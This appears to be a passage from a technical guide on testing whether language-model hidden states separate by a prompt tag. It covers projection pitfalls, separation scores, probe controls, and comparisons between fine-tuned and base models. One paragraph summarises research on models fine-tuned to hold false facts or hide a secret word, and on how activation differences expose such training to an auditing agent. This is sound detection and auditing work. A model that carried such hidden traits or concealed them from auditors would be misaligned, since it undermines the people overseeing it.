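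*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that models without such extreme values need hundreds of components to explain 50–90% of the variance, whereas models with very large values in the middle layers need only one or two in those layers. Two axes may therefore show only a small part of the variance, or nearly all of it but with most of it unrelated to the tags.

### Linear discriminant analysis

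Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to choose its axis. For two groups with means μ₀ and μ₁ and average within-group covariance W, it looks for the direction w that maximises

J(w) = [w · (μ₁ − μ₀)]² / (wᵀ W w)

The numerator is the squared gap between the group means along w, and the denominator is the variance within the groups. When W is invertible, the solution is proportional to W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). In the three-direction example, LDA would find the tag direction that PCA left off the plot. Two tags give only one LDA axis, so the plot's second axis must come from another method, such as PCA on the remaining directions.

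However, LDA can show a gap where none exists. The tag experiment has 400 states with 2,560 coordinates each. Unless some state is an exact linear combination of the others, a linear function can assign them any 400 values. It can assign 0 to every state with one label and 1 to every state with the other, even if the researcher assigned the labels at random. The plot would then show two perfect clusters, each at a single value. Adding a constant to the diagonal of W, a common form of regularisation, reduces this overfitting but does not eliminate it.

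The remedy is to fit the axis on some contents and plot only the others. A gap between the held-out states then reflects a real difference, and its size relative to their spread is meaningful for that axis. The same applies to any axis that depends on labels, including the difference between two group means. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* estimates such a direction on half of its trials and scores the other half.

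### t-SNE

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the t-SNE procedure. It first converts distances between hidden states into neighbour probabilities:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

pᵢⱼ = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

The researcher sets the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy of p(· | i) in bits and works roughly as the number of neighbours each point has. The algorithm chooses each σᵢ to match it. Next, t-SNE gives every prompt a position yᵢ in the plane and computes similar probabilities there with a Student-t kernel, whose long tail lets dissimilar points spread out:

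qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

It then moves the points to reduce the KL divergence Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). Pairs with a high pᵢⱼ have the most weight in this sum, so separating neighbours increases it a lot, while the exact distance between points that were not neighbours has little effect. Because each point has its own σᵢ, dense and sparse groups can also end up similar in size. Cluster sizes and gap widths in the plot therefore don't measure distances between the hidden states.

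Bergam and colleagues prove the stronger result that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the set of possible t-SNE plots unchanged. The addition multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator in p(j | i) by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. For example, suppose the squared distance is 100 between any two states with the same tag and 101 between any two with different tags. Subtracting 99 gives a second dataset with squared distances of 1 and 2, and t-SNE has the same set of possible plots for both. But states with the other tag are only 0.5% further away than states with the same tag in the first dataset, compared with 41% in the second.

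They show that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation, as measured by the silhouette score. They start with 200 points at equal distances from one another, then change those distances by about 1% in deliberately designed ways, which produces very different plots. They note that many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances, which makes the result relevant to hidden states. A clear t-SNE gap between two tags may be good evidence that the tag affects which states are neighbours, but it is a poor measure of how strong that effect is.

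t-SNE can also hide structure that is present in the data. In one experiment, Bergam and colleagues added a single point at the overall mean of high-dimensional data with two clusters, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely far from all the others, so a prompt with an outlying hidden state may appear inside a cluster.

Low perplexity can also make t-SNE break a structureless cloud into clumps. At a perplexity of 3, each point has about three effective neighbours, so even in random data, points that happen to be close together can form groups, with little to stop those groups from drifting apart. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so the clumps would rarely match the tags across hundreds of prompts, but they easily could across a dozen. Running t-SNE with the same settings on random vectors with the same covariance as the hidden states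 shows what it produces when the data has no groups.

With crossed prompts, each state's nearest neighbour will be the same definition under the other tag if changing the definition moves the hidden state more than changing the tag does. At low perplexity, t-SNE may then draw 200 small pairs instead of two clusters, even if the tag has a consistent effect.

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, plotted hidden states from distilgpt2, gpt2 and gpt2-medium using a perplexity of 3. They averaged the final-layer states over all tokens of each prompt, with prompts drawn from sentiment, addition and question-answering tasks. In their reading, larger models have more distinct clusters, and more distinct clusters go with higher probe accuracy. But probe accuracy was 67% on distilgpt2, 60% on gpt2 and 73% on gpt2-medium, so it fell between the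 smallest model and the middle one, even though they read the middle model's clusters as more distinct.

They describe a second set of plots, with four tasks and a perplexity of 5, in almost the opposite way. Here distilgpt2 has compact, well-separated clusters, while the tasks blend together in gpt2-medium. The tasks and the perplexity both changed, so the plots can't show which caused the reversal. Neither set supports a firm conclusion about model size.

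### UMAP

UMAP builds a graph that links each state to its k nearest neighbours. With d for the distance between two states and ρᵢ for the distance from state i to its nearest neighbour, the strength of a link is

v(j | i) = exp(−max(0, d(hᵢ, hⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

vᵢⱼ = v(j | i) + v(i | j) − v(j | i) v(i | j)

The algorithm sets σᵢ so that the k strengths from each point sum to log₂ k. In the plane, the strength of a link is wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b depend on a minimum-distance setting. UMAP then arranges the points to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths:

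Σ [ vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ)) ]

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Subtracting ρᵢ gives every state at least one link of full strength, however isolated it is, so the plot loses information about how dense or remote a group was. Cluster size also depends on the minimum-distance setting, and, as in t-SNE, the gaps between clusters don't reliably measure how far apart the groups were. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) warns that UMAP can create false structure and too many clusters when researchers use it carelessly.

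Ning and colleagues tested how much their UMAP plots changed between runs. The outputs of attention modules and MLPs in GPT-2 and LLaMa separated every time, but the layout was less stable. In three of six LLaMa runs, a few distant outliers squeezed the other points into a smaller area, severely in one case. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 states instead of 100,000 almost always produced extreme outliers, and a day of adjusting the settings did not remove them.

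Two of these outliers, a full stop in one text and a vertical bar in another, were almost on top of each other in the UMAP plot. The cosine similarity of their hidden states was only about 0.08, meaning the vectors were nearly orthogonal. Points can therefore be close in a UMAP plot without having similar hidden states.

The PCA plots of the same outputs also separate the two colours, but for these plots Ning and colleagues averaged the states over 128 texts for GPT-2 and 64 for LLaMa. If the texts vary independently, averaging reduces the spread within each group by a factor of about 11 for GPT-2 and 8 for LLaMa, without changing the distance between the group means. The clusters therefore look much tighter than they would for individual states. Averaging didn't create the separation, since the UMAP plots show it without averaging.

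### When several methods agree

t-SNE and UMAP both balance attraction between neighbours against repulsion, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and PCA, which works differently. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work showing that changing one t-SNE setting, the early exaggeration, gives a range of plots that includes UMAP's.

In the language plots in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, all three projection methods show the language clusters mixing in the middle layers of both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The full hidden states support this pattern. For one set of logic problems in English and Chinese, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of translations in Llama rises from 0.58 at the first layer to 0.85 at the thirteenth, then falls to 0.36 at the last.

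The middle layers may still encode the language despite the mixing in the plot. A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees, and part of that difference could be consistent across problems and lie outside the plotted dimensions. A probe on the full states would test this better than another projection.

### What to report with a plot

Published plots often lack the details needed to check them. Raja and Vats don't give the number of prompts or the random seed. The appendix with the language plots doesn't give the perplexity, the number of neighbours or the seed. Ning and colleagues say they used GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but they number its layers from 0 to 11, which matches the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2.

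A report on the tag test should state:

- the exact model, the number of contents and tags, and the full prompt template, including any start token the tokenizer adds;
- the token or tokens read, and any left out of an average;
- the layer, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and whether the state comes before or after normalisation;
- every step before the projection, in order, such as removing outliers, averaging, centring, scaling or an initial reduction by PCA;
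- for PCA, the states used to fit it, the share of variance on each axis, and plots of some later components;
- for LDA, the regularisation, and which contents the researcher used for fitting and which for plotting;
- for t-SNE, the perplexity, early exaggeration, starting positions and number of iterations;
- for UMAP, the number of neighbours, minimum distance and distance measure;
- for both t-SNE and UMAP, the software version and the seed, with plots from several seeds and more than one perplexity or neighbour count.

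## Measuring how well the groups separate

A separation score can be more reliable than a plot if it is computed from the hidden states themselves. A score computed from the plotted points would include any gaps that t-SNE or UMAP exaggerated and miss any differences that PCA omitted. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) omits plots for this reason and measures separability directly in 2,088 sets of hidden states from 11 models.

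*Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes* (2022) recommends training a probe before looking at a t-SNE plot. For some of its tasks, a classifier was accurate although the plot showed no clusters. Another plot had two clear clusters that did not match the two classes.

Researchers can also measure separation after reducing the states with PCA, if they state how many components they kept. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) reduces the states of speech models to 36 dimensions, once with PCA and once with LDA, fitting each reduction on one set of speakers and scoring it on others. The LDA version is an easier test because LDA, unlike PCA, uses the labels.

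### Four measures

The silhouette score compares distances within and between groups. For state i, let aᵢ be its mean distance to the other states with the same tag and bᵢ its mean distance to the states with the other tag (or, with several tags, the nearest other group). Then

s(i) = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

The score for the whole set is the average of the scores for each state. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when states are no nearer to their own group than to the other. It measures whether the tag noticeably affects how far apart the states are.

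The second measure tests whether someone who did not know the tags could find them. K-means divides the states into k groups by assigning each state to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the mean of its group, and repeating until nothing changes. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) then compares these groups with the tags:

ARI = (R − E) / (M − E)

R is the number of pairs of states that are together in both groupings. E is the value of R expected by chance for groups of those sizes, and M is the number of pairs that are together in a grouping, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It can be low even when the states contain the tag, since k-means may have divided the definitions by topic instead.

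Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts from a table of the distances between every pair of states. The researcher makes a second table, with 0 for pairs that share a tag and 1 for pairs that do not, and correlates the two. The correlation indicates how well the tag accounts for the overall pattern of distances. The researcher can test topic or prompt length in the same way, with a table for each. Because each state contributes to many entries in a table, the researcher should test significance by shuffling the tags among the states and rebuilding the second table.

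A linear probe learns a direction w and an offset b, usually by logistic regression:

P(s₁ | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The researcher fits w and b on some definitions and measures accuracy on others. This held-out accuracy shows whether a single flat boundary can identify the tag when the content is new.

### How the measures can disagree

Suppose there are two groups of states in 4,096 dimensions. Within each group, every coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, and the group means differ by 6 along one axis only. The average squared distance between two states is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192 within a group and 8,192 + 36 = 8,228 between groups. Typical distances are therefore about 90.5 and 90.7, and the silhouette score is about 0.002. Individual distances have a standard deviation of about 1, so two states from the same group are further apart than two from different groups in about 44% of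 comparisons.

The best linear classifier uses only one axis. Its boundary lies halfway between the means, three standard deviations from each, and it classifies about 99.9% of cases correctly.

The silhouette is low because 4,095 of the directions are unrelated to the tag. The table shows the result of keeping only the tag's axis and 15 others, with 200 states per tag.

| Measure | All 4,096 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
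|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score | 0.002 | about 0.3 |
| ARI of k-means with the tags | near 0 | near 1 |
| RSA correlation with the tags | about 0.1 | about 0.75 |
| Best linear classifier | 99.9% | 99.9% |

K-means fails in the full space because each state pulls its group's centre towards itself. In a group of 200, this makes the state's squared distance to its own centre about 41 smaller than its squared distance to the other centre. For a typical state, the tag offsets at most about 36 of this difference, so a state that starts in the wrong group usually stays there. In 16 dimensions the difference falls to 0.16, and k-means doesn't have this problem. A silhouette score or an ARI therefore means little without the number of dimensions.

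A silhouette of 0.002 is still clear evidence of a difference, because shuffling the tags in this example would give a score within about 0.0002 of zero.

In crossed prompts, each definition appears under both tags, so every state has a twin in the other group. Suppose the tag shifts every state by exactly 6 along the same axis and changes nothing else. The twin is then only 6 away, while the other 199 states with that tag are about 90.7 away. The average of all 200 distances, bᵢ, is 90.3, which is less than the average distance of 90.5 within the group. The silhouette is therefore slightly negative even though the tag has a consistent effect. Leaving the twin out raises bᵢ to about 90.7 and makes the silhouette slightly positive.

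In the Gaussian example, a gap separates the groups along one axis, but a probe can succeed without one. If states fill a cube evenly and the label records which half each state is in, a flat boundary classifies every state correctly even though the cube contains no clusters. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, compared probing with clustering in image classifiers, using 90,000 images from 300 classes and a clustering method based on density peaks. In ResNet152, linear probe accuracy rose almost steadily through the layers, while the ARI stayed near zero until probe accuracy had reached its maximum.

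The ARI can also understate how orderly the groups are. In the last layer of another of Doimo's models, a vision transformer, the method found about 605 clusters for the 300 classes, and the ARI was only about 0.55. Yet in clusters of 200 to 400 images, the most common class made up 88% of the images on average.

The measures sometimes agree. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports that silhouette scores and probe accuracy were almost perfectly correlated (R² above 0.98) across sets of image classes in a vision model called iBOT. The measures are likely to agree when the labels account for much of the variation between states. A tag that changes one token in a 50-token definition may account for very little of that variation. In the tag test, high probe accuracy with a silhouette near zero would mean that the states encode the tag but differ mostly for other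 reasons.

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) use another measure, manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes a linear classifier can separate per dimension. They gave language models five worked examples and asked them to classify sentences. Accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on the examples, but the capacity of the last token's final-layer states hardly changed. Well-separated states therefore don't guarantee the right output, and only interventions can show whether the model uses the separation.

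### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A linear probe, like an LDA axis, can fit any labels when there are fewer states than dimensions. The reasoning study by Sahoo and colleagues had 750 states with 5,120 dimensions each. If such states are in general position (with no exact alignments among them), a probe can score 100% on its training data even with random labels. Even with 10,242 states in general position, about twice the number of dimensions, half of all labellings are still linearly separable. Sahoo and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting cross-validated accuracy.

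Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, checked how often separation on the training set occurs in practice. They trained linear classifiers on the states of a 28-layer model for six datasets, which gave 168 combinations of dataset and layer. In 152 of these, a classifier made no training errors. The researchers treat this count as a diagnostic rather than proof of separability in each case, because some fits did not fully converge.

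Perfect training accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on new examples. For HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and ordinary posts, a classifier separated the training data perfectly in 26 of the 28 layers. But Gao and colleagues' own probe, at its best layer, reached between 74% and 79% accuracy on held-out data across six models.

*DirectProbe* (2021) uses training accuracy to check whether any linear boundary can separate a set of states by label. It warns that finding one does not mean that the task is easy or that a linear classifier is the best choice.

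Held-out accuracy depends on how much data the probe was trained on. In the Gaussian example, a probe that uses the difference between the two group means would reach about 98% with 200 training states per tag but only about 80% with 20, even though the states would encode the tag equally well in both cases. A low score from a small dataset may therefore reflect the probe's limitations, so comparisons between layers or models should use the same number of training examples.

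### Controls for a probe

In a **permutation test**, the researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis and compares the real score with the scores from shuffled labels. Each repeat has to include choosing the best layer, as in Noël's reanalysis. With crossed prompts, the shuffle should randomly keep or swap the two labels within each definition, so that every definition still appears once under each label.

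*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shuffles labels only among tokens that are alike in frequency, length, vector norm and type. A probe can still use those features to predict the shuffled labels. An ordinary shuffle would prevent this, making the real probe look better than it should.

**Control tasks.** A flexible probe may learn the labels itself instead of finding them in the states. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word type a random label that it kept in every sentence. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which. They defined

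selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective. This is one reason to prefer a linear probe for the tag test.

Later studies have used "selectivity" for a different comparison. *Where meaning lives* (2026), for example, uses it for the gap between performance on real labels and on permuted ones. The two controls can give different results because a probe can learn a word's fixed random label and reuse it when the word recurs, but can't do this when labels are shuffled separately for each example. Researchers should therefore report which control they used.

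In the tag test, a direct copy of the control task would give each definition a random label. If the test set contains only new definitions, memorising those labels cannot help, and the control score will be about 50% for any probe. A control based on a suspected proxy is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success was more common for earlier positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position. A researcher who suspects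 that a tag probe relies on layout could similarly shuffle the tags within each layout.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to control tasks. Its probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that hidden states may already contain what the control task requires. A word's random label depends only on the word's identity, which the states usually encode well, so a high control score may reflect the information in the states rather than the probe's own capacity to learn. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes of the same kind than for ranking very different ones.

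*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that avoids much of this tuning. It estimates how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The total also reflects how hard the probe is to learn, so labels that need a complicated probe or many examples take more bits. The measure can therefore distinguish two layers even when probes reach 100% accuracy on both, which is likely in the tag test.

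A baseline classifier that sees only word counts or prompt length shows how much a probe could achieve from surface features. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 requests with misleading wording to test whether hidden states reveal which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified all three aspects of a request correctly 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91–38.64% for classifiers based on word counts, short phrases or sentence embeddings. Because the wording was misleading, this result is stronger evidence than outperforming the baselines on ordinary requests would have been, but it rules out only the cues that those baselines could detect.

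In the tag test, a word-count classifier will score 100% if its input includes the tag, so that score is uninformative. A useful baseline is the same classifier given the prompts without the tag. In a crossed set, removing the tag makes the two versions of each definition identical, so the classifier should score exactly 50% if both versions are in the test set. Any other score means that the prompts differ in some way besides the tag.

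A baseline below chance also needs an explanation. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) reports a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968 for a probe that identifies a persona's nationality, against 0.499 with shuffled labels and 0.371 for a classifier given only the surface text. The last figure is well below the 0.5 or so that a classifier with no information would score. The splitting error described earlier, in which similar texts with opposite labels are divided between the training and test sets, may have caused this. The 0.371 is therefore weak evidence that the surface text carried no information about nationality.

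Keeping each definition entirely in the training set or the test set can change how probes compare, as well as their scores. Gao and colleagues compared random splits with splits by subject on CounterFact, a set of true and false statements. Under random splits, their probe outperformed a more complex one by 1.94 percentage points at the best layer. When they kept all statements about a subject together, the lead shrank to 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.61), and the complex probe's accuracy rose from about 82% to 86%. This would be expected if, under random splits, the complex probe had memorised subjects that appear in both true and false statements, but they did not test that explanation.

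They also kept test data out of every earlier decision. They standardised the states using means and standard deviations from the training set, then chose the regularisation strength and the best layer on a separate validation set. With only 200 definitions, a researcher may prefer nested cross-validation, which repeats these choices inside each training fold and uses more of the data.

A single train/test split can give a good result by chance, so researchers usually repeat the analysis with several random seeds. If the seed changes only the probe's starting point, the spread of results shows whether the fitting is stable. If it changes the split, the spread shows how much the result depends on which definitions the probe learned from. Neither makes up for having too few definitions. At a true accuracy of 97%, accuracy measured on 80 independent test states has a standard error of about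 2 percentage points, even if every seed gives the same result.

### Reporting accuracy with distance

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) is a useful example of how to report results. Yeh and Li studied how relevant and irrelevant documents change the hidden state of the last prompt token in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model receives retrieved documents along with a question. They used three models and four question-answering datasets, and began with PCA plots.

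To check the plots, they listed five comparisons and the degree of separation they expected in each. For every comparison they split the data 80/20, reduced the states to 16 dimensions with PCA, scaled each state to length 1 and trained a linear probe with ten random seeds. They then reported the mean and standard deviation of two numbers. One was accuracy, and the other was the average distance from the probe's boundary:

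d = (1/N) Σᵢ |w · xᵢ + b| / ‖w‖

where the xᵢ are the N test states. Scaling the states to length 1 matters here, because otherwise d would grow with the length of the vectors.

The second number revealed a difference that accuracy could not. Probes distinguished prompts without a document from prompts with a random document almost perfectly, and did nearly as well when the document was relevant. But the average distance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was much smaller for relevant documents:

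| Model | No document vs random document | No document vs relevant document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Llama4-17B | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Yeh and Li conclude that relevant documents leave the states separable but close to where they would be without a document.

Reporting every model and dataset also reveals exceptions that a single summary of a comparison would hide. The researchers expected that adding distracting documents to a relevant one would make little difference, and most of the probe's accuracies were low. But on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the probe scored 0.98 for Gemma3-27B and 0.93 for Llama4-17B, with average distances of only 0.26 and 0.18.

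Reducing the states to 16 dimensions makes overfitting much less likely, because a linear probe cannot fit arbitrary labels for hundreds of points in so few dimensions. But PCA may discard the tag if its direction has little variance, so the tag test should also include a regularised probe on the full states. Another limitation is that the distance measure grows when the states within each group spread out along w. Dividing the gap between the group means by the standard deviation within groups corrects for this, with both measured along w on held-out states. In the Gaussian example, that ratio would be 6 along the best direction.

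### Predicting hidden states from features

A probe that predicts the tag may rely on something that varies with it, such as source or length. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address correlated features by reversing the prediction. Their "encoding probe" is a ridge regression that predicts the hidden states from a list of candidate features. They measure the share of variance it fails to explain,

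UV = (residual sum of squares) / (total sum of squares) = 1 − R²

on held-out data. They then remove one set of features, fit the regression again and record how much UV rises. The rise is what those features contribute beyond all the others. If the remaining features can stand in for the missing ones, it will be close to zero.

This can reverse the conclusion drawn from ordinary probes. In wav2vec2-base, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet removing the phonetic features raised UV more than removing the speaker's identity, so speech sounds accounted for more of the variation in the states.

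Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned versions of the model. In the version fine-tuned to identify speakers, removing the speaker's identity pushed UV close to 1 in the top layers, while removing the phonetic features made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds in those layers more accurately than the baseline. They also used the method to separate grammar from word meaning in BERT, a text model. Grammatical features improved the prediction even when the regression already had a vector for each word, so word identity does not fully explain why probes can detect grammar.

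For the tag test, the features could be the tag, an embedding of the definition's text, the prompt's length and its layout. In the Gaussian example, the tag accounts for 9 of the 4,105 units of total variance, so removing it from the features would raise UV by about 0.2 percentage points. Predicting the tag from the hidden states is still 99.9% accurate. The two figures are compatible because the first reflects the tag's share of the total variance, while the second measures how reliably the tag can be identified from the states.

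The encoding probe cannot separate features that always occur together, such as tag and source in the earlier example of encyclopedia articles and forum posts. Removing just one barely changes UV, while removing both raises it, so the researcher still needs crossed prompts.

The results also depend on which features the researcher includes and in how much detail each is described. A set of 300 numbers for word meaning can explain more variance than a single number for length partly because it gives the regression more variables to fit, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking features. Their regression is linear, so it may miss effects that depend on combinations of features, such as a tag that matters only for some topics. The variance a feature explains may also not match its importance to the output, which the method cannot measure because it observes the states without changing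 them.

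## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model

A separation score from the fine-tuned model alone can't show what fine-tuning added, because the base model may separate the same two tags just as well. The researcher runs identical prompts, including the chat template and any system prompt, through both models, reads the hidden states of the same token at the same layers, and applies the same measure. Both models should run at the same numerical precision, since storing weights in fewer bits changes the hidden states slightly.

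### Separation after minus before

Write S(M, tags) for the separation between a pair of tags in model M at a chosen layer. The estimate of learned separation is

Δ = [S(fine-tuned, trained) − S(base, trained)] − [S(fine-tuned, dummy) − S(base, dummy)]

The first bracket is the growth in separation for the trained tags. The second is the growth for dummy tags, which may also separate further, for example if fine-tuning makes the model depend more on whatever string opens the prompt.

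Suppose S is the gap between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups, measured on held-out definitions, and that fine-tuning raises it from 2.0 to 5.0 for the trained pair and from 2.0 to 3.2 for the dummy pair. Δ is then 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8. The remaining 1.2, or 40% of the trained pair's increase, was not specific to the trained tags.

Probe accuracy would be a worse choice for S because it levels off near 100%. If the states within each group were Gaussian, the best linear probe would rise from 84% to 99% on the trained pair and from 84% to 95% on the dummy pair, so Δ would be only about 5 percentage points. Increasing the ratio further, from 5 to 8, would add less than one point.

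The dummy pair should start at about the same separation as the trained pair. If the trained pair goes from 3 to 6 and the dummy pair goes from 1 to 2, both separations have doubled, but Δ is 3 − 1 = 2. On a logarithmic scale Δ would be zero, and the data give no reason to prefer either scale. When both pairs start at the same separation, Δ has the same sign on either scale. The researcher can test many random strings in the base model and keep the pairs whose separation matches that of the trained pair.

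The researcher can estimate the uncertainty in Δ by resampling whole definitions, keeping each definition's states together. This accounts only for variation from the choice of definitions. The fine-tuned model also depends on the random seed and on which string the researcher assigned to each role, so the better check is to repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds and swap the two strings in half the runs.

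### Exposure to the tags

Dummy tags don't control for familiarity, which could push the trained pair apart by itself. To test this, the researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the same data with the tags shuffled among the definitions. This control model sees each tag just as often and in the same place, but the tag no longer predicts whether a definition agrees with the answers. Both fine-tuned models start from the same base, so its score cancels and the comparison is simply

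Δ′ = S(fine-tuned, trained) − S(shuffled control, trained)

after the same number of training steps. If Δ′ is near zero, exposure explains the growth.

Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, show when the separation appears. Good evidence would be the trained pair moving apart when the model's outputs begin to depend on the tag, while the dummy pair does not. Without the dummy pair, the timing is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that grow during training will be correlated.

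### The global shift

Fine-tuning moves the hidden states on all inputs, whether or not they contain a tag. The earlier decomposition of a hidden state now needs a version for each model M:

h_M(c, s) = m_M + a_M(c) + b_M(s) + e_M(c, s)

The global shift is g = m_ft − m_base, the average difference between the two models' states over all the prompts. The change in the effect of the tag is

[b_ft(s₁) − b_ft(s₀)] − [b_base(s₁) − b_base(s₀)]

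The shift doesn't appear in this expression, so it can be large when the change in the tag's effect is zero.

In a joint projection, which plots both models' states on the same axes, the shift can easily dominate. If it has length 10 and the tags are 2 apart in both models, the variance is 25 along the shift and 1 along the tag direction. PCA will then probably put the shift on its first axis, and the plot will show one cloud per model. It would look the same even if fine-tuning had not changed how the model represents the tags.

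*When the Pure Reasoner Meets the Impossible Object* reports a separation of this kind in prompts that have no structural variable. The study compares the base Llama-3.1-8B model with two LoRA adapters. One adapter was trained on 110 statements that an invented object, Artifact Alpha, is both a square and a circle, and the other on 950 tautologies and dictionary definitions. For each of the seven prompts, the study fitted an LDA classifier to hidden states from the other six and used it to identify which of the three versions had produced each held-out state.

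The study used three principal components because that number gave the highest accuracy. This biases the score upwards, but chance was 33%, so the choice can hardly account for a score of 100%. The separation also appears with the adapter trained on definitions, although that training had nothing to do with the object in the prompts.

The shift between the base model and the square-and-circle adapter was smaller on one prompt, which asks what solid could have both square-like and circle-like properties. The study's interpretation is that the model's ability to combine the two ideas collapsed. A simpler explanation is that the question doesn't name Artifact Alpha, so it resembles the training statements less. Asking every question once with the trained name and once with a dummy name would test this explanation. It would also test whether the fine-tuned model conditions on its input, which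 a comparison with the base model alone doesn't do.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines the shift in 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as implanting false facts about baking or making a model hide a secret word. They derive from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study runs N = 10,000 samples of unrelated text through each fine-tuned model and its base, and averages the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five token positions j:

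δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σ [h_ft,j − h_base,j]

The texts are unrelated to one another and to the fine-tuning data, so the average mostly reflects what fine-tuning adds regardless of content.

This average contains information about the training data. To interpret it, the study inserted the vector into an unrelated prompt and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, the top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding the vector to a fine-tuned model's states while it generated text made the output resemble the fine-tuning data. A GPT-5 agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models.

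The shift also affects behaviour. When the researchers removed it, the fine-tuned models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. A model fine-tuned on tagged definitions could similarly become more likely to write definitions under every tag. This effect of training would be visible in the hidden states, even though the model would not be conditioning on the tag. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

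Subtracting each model's mean hidden state across both tags removes the shift. The researcher can then fit one PCA to the centred states of both models, so that the two plots have the same axes.

Skipping this step can also make a probe fail. Suppose a probe with direction w and offset b separates the tags in the base model, and fine-tuning changes nothing except to add g to every state. The probe's output becomes

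w · (h + g) + b = (w · h + b) + w · g

If w · g is large enough, the probe assigns every state to the same tag and its accuracy drops to 50%, even though states with different tags are as far apart as before. Training a new probe on each model avoids this problem.

Scaling states to length 1 can make the tags seem closer together after fine-tuning even when the gap between them hasn't changed. For example, a gap of 2 between states of length 10 becomes 0.2 after scaling. If fine-tuning adds the same shift of length 10 to both states, at right angles to them and to the gap, their length grows to about 14 and the scaled gap falls to 0.14. Centring should therefore come before scaling.

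### Clusters that form during training

Training can make a model's hidden states form clusters that reflect what a prompt asks for. Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, trained a six-layer model with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 50 invented tasks. Each task was a small table pairing input tokens with output tokens. Each prompt contained one input token and an instruction, which was a string of symbols generated from a fixed pattern. Each task had about 152 instructions. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model needed the instruction to answer correctly.

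Wu and Varshney ran k-means on the hidden states at the input token and compared the resulting groups with the tasks. The match improved during training until it levelled off at a high value, and it was generally better in higher layers. It hardly changed at the embedding layer, which serves as a control because the state there depends only on the input token, not on the instruction.

Similar wording could have produced the same clusters, so the researchers added instructions that differed from the originals by one word but belonged to a different task, with the same inputs and different outputs. By late in training, most of these new instructions were in different clusters from the originals.

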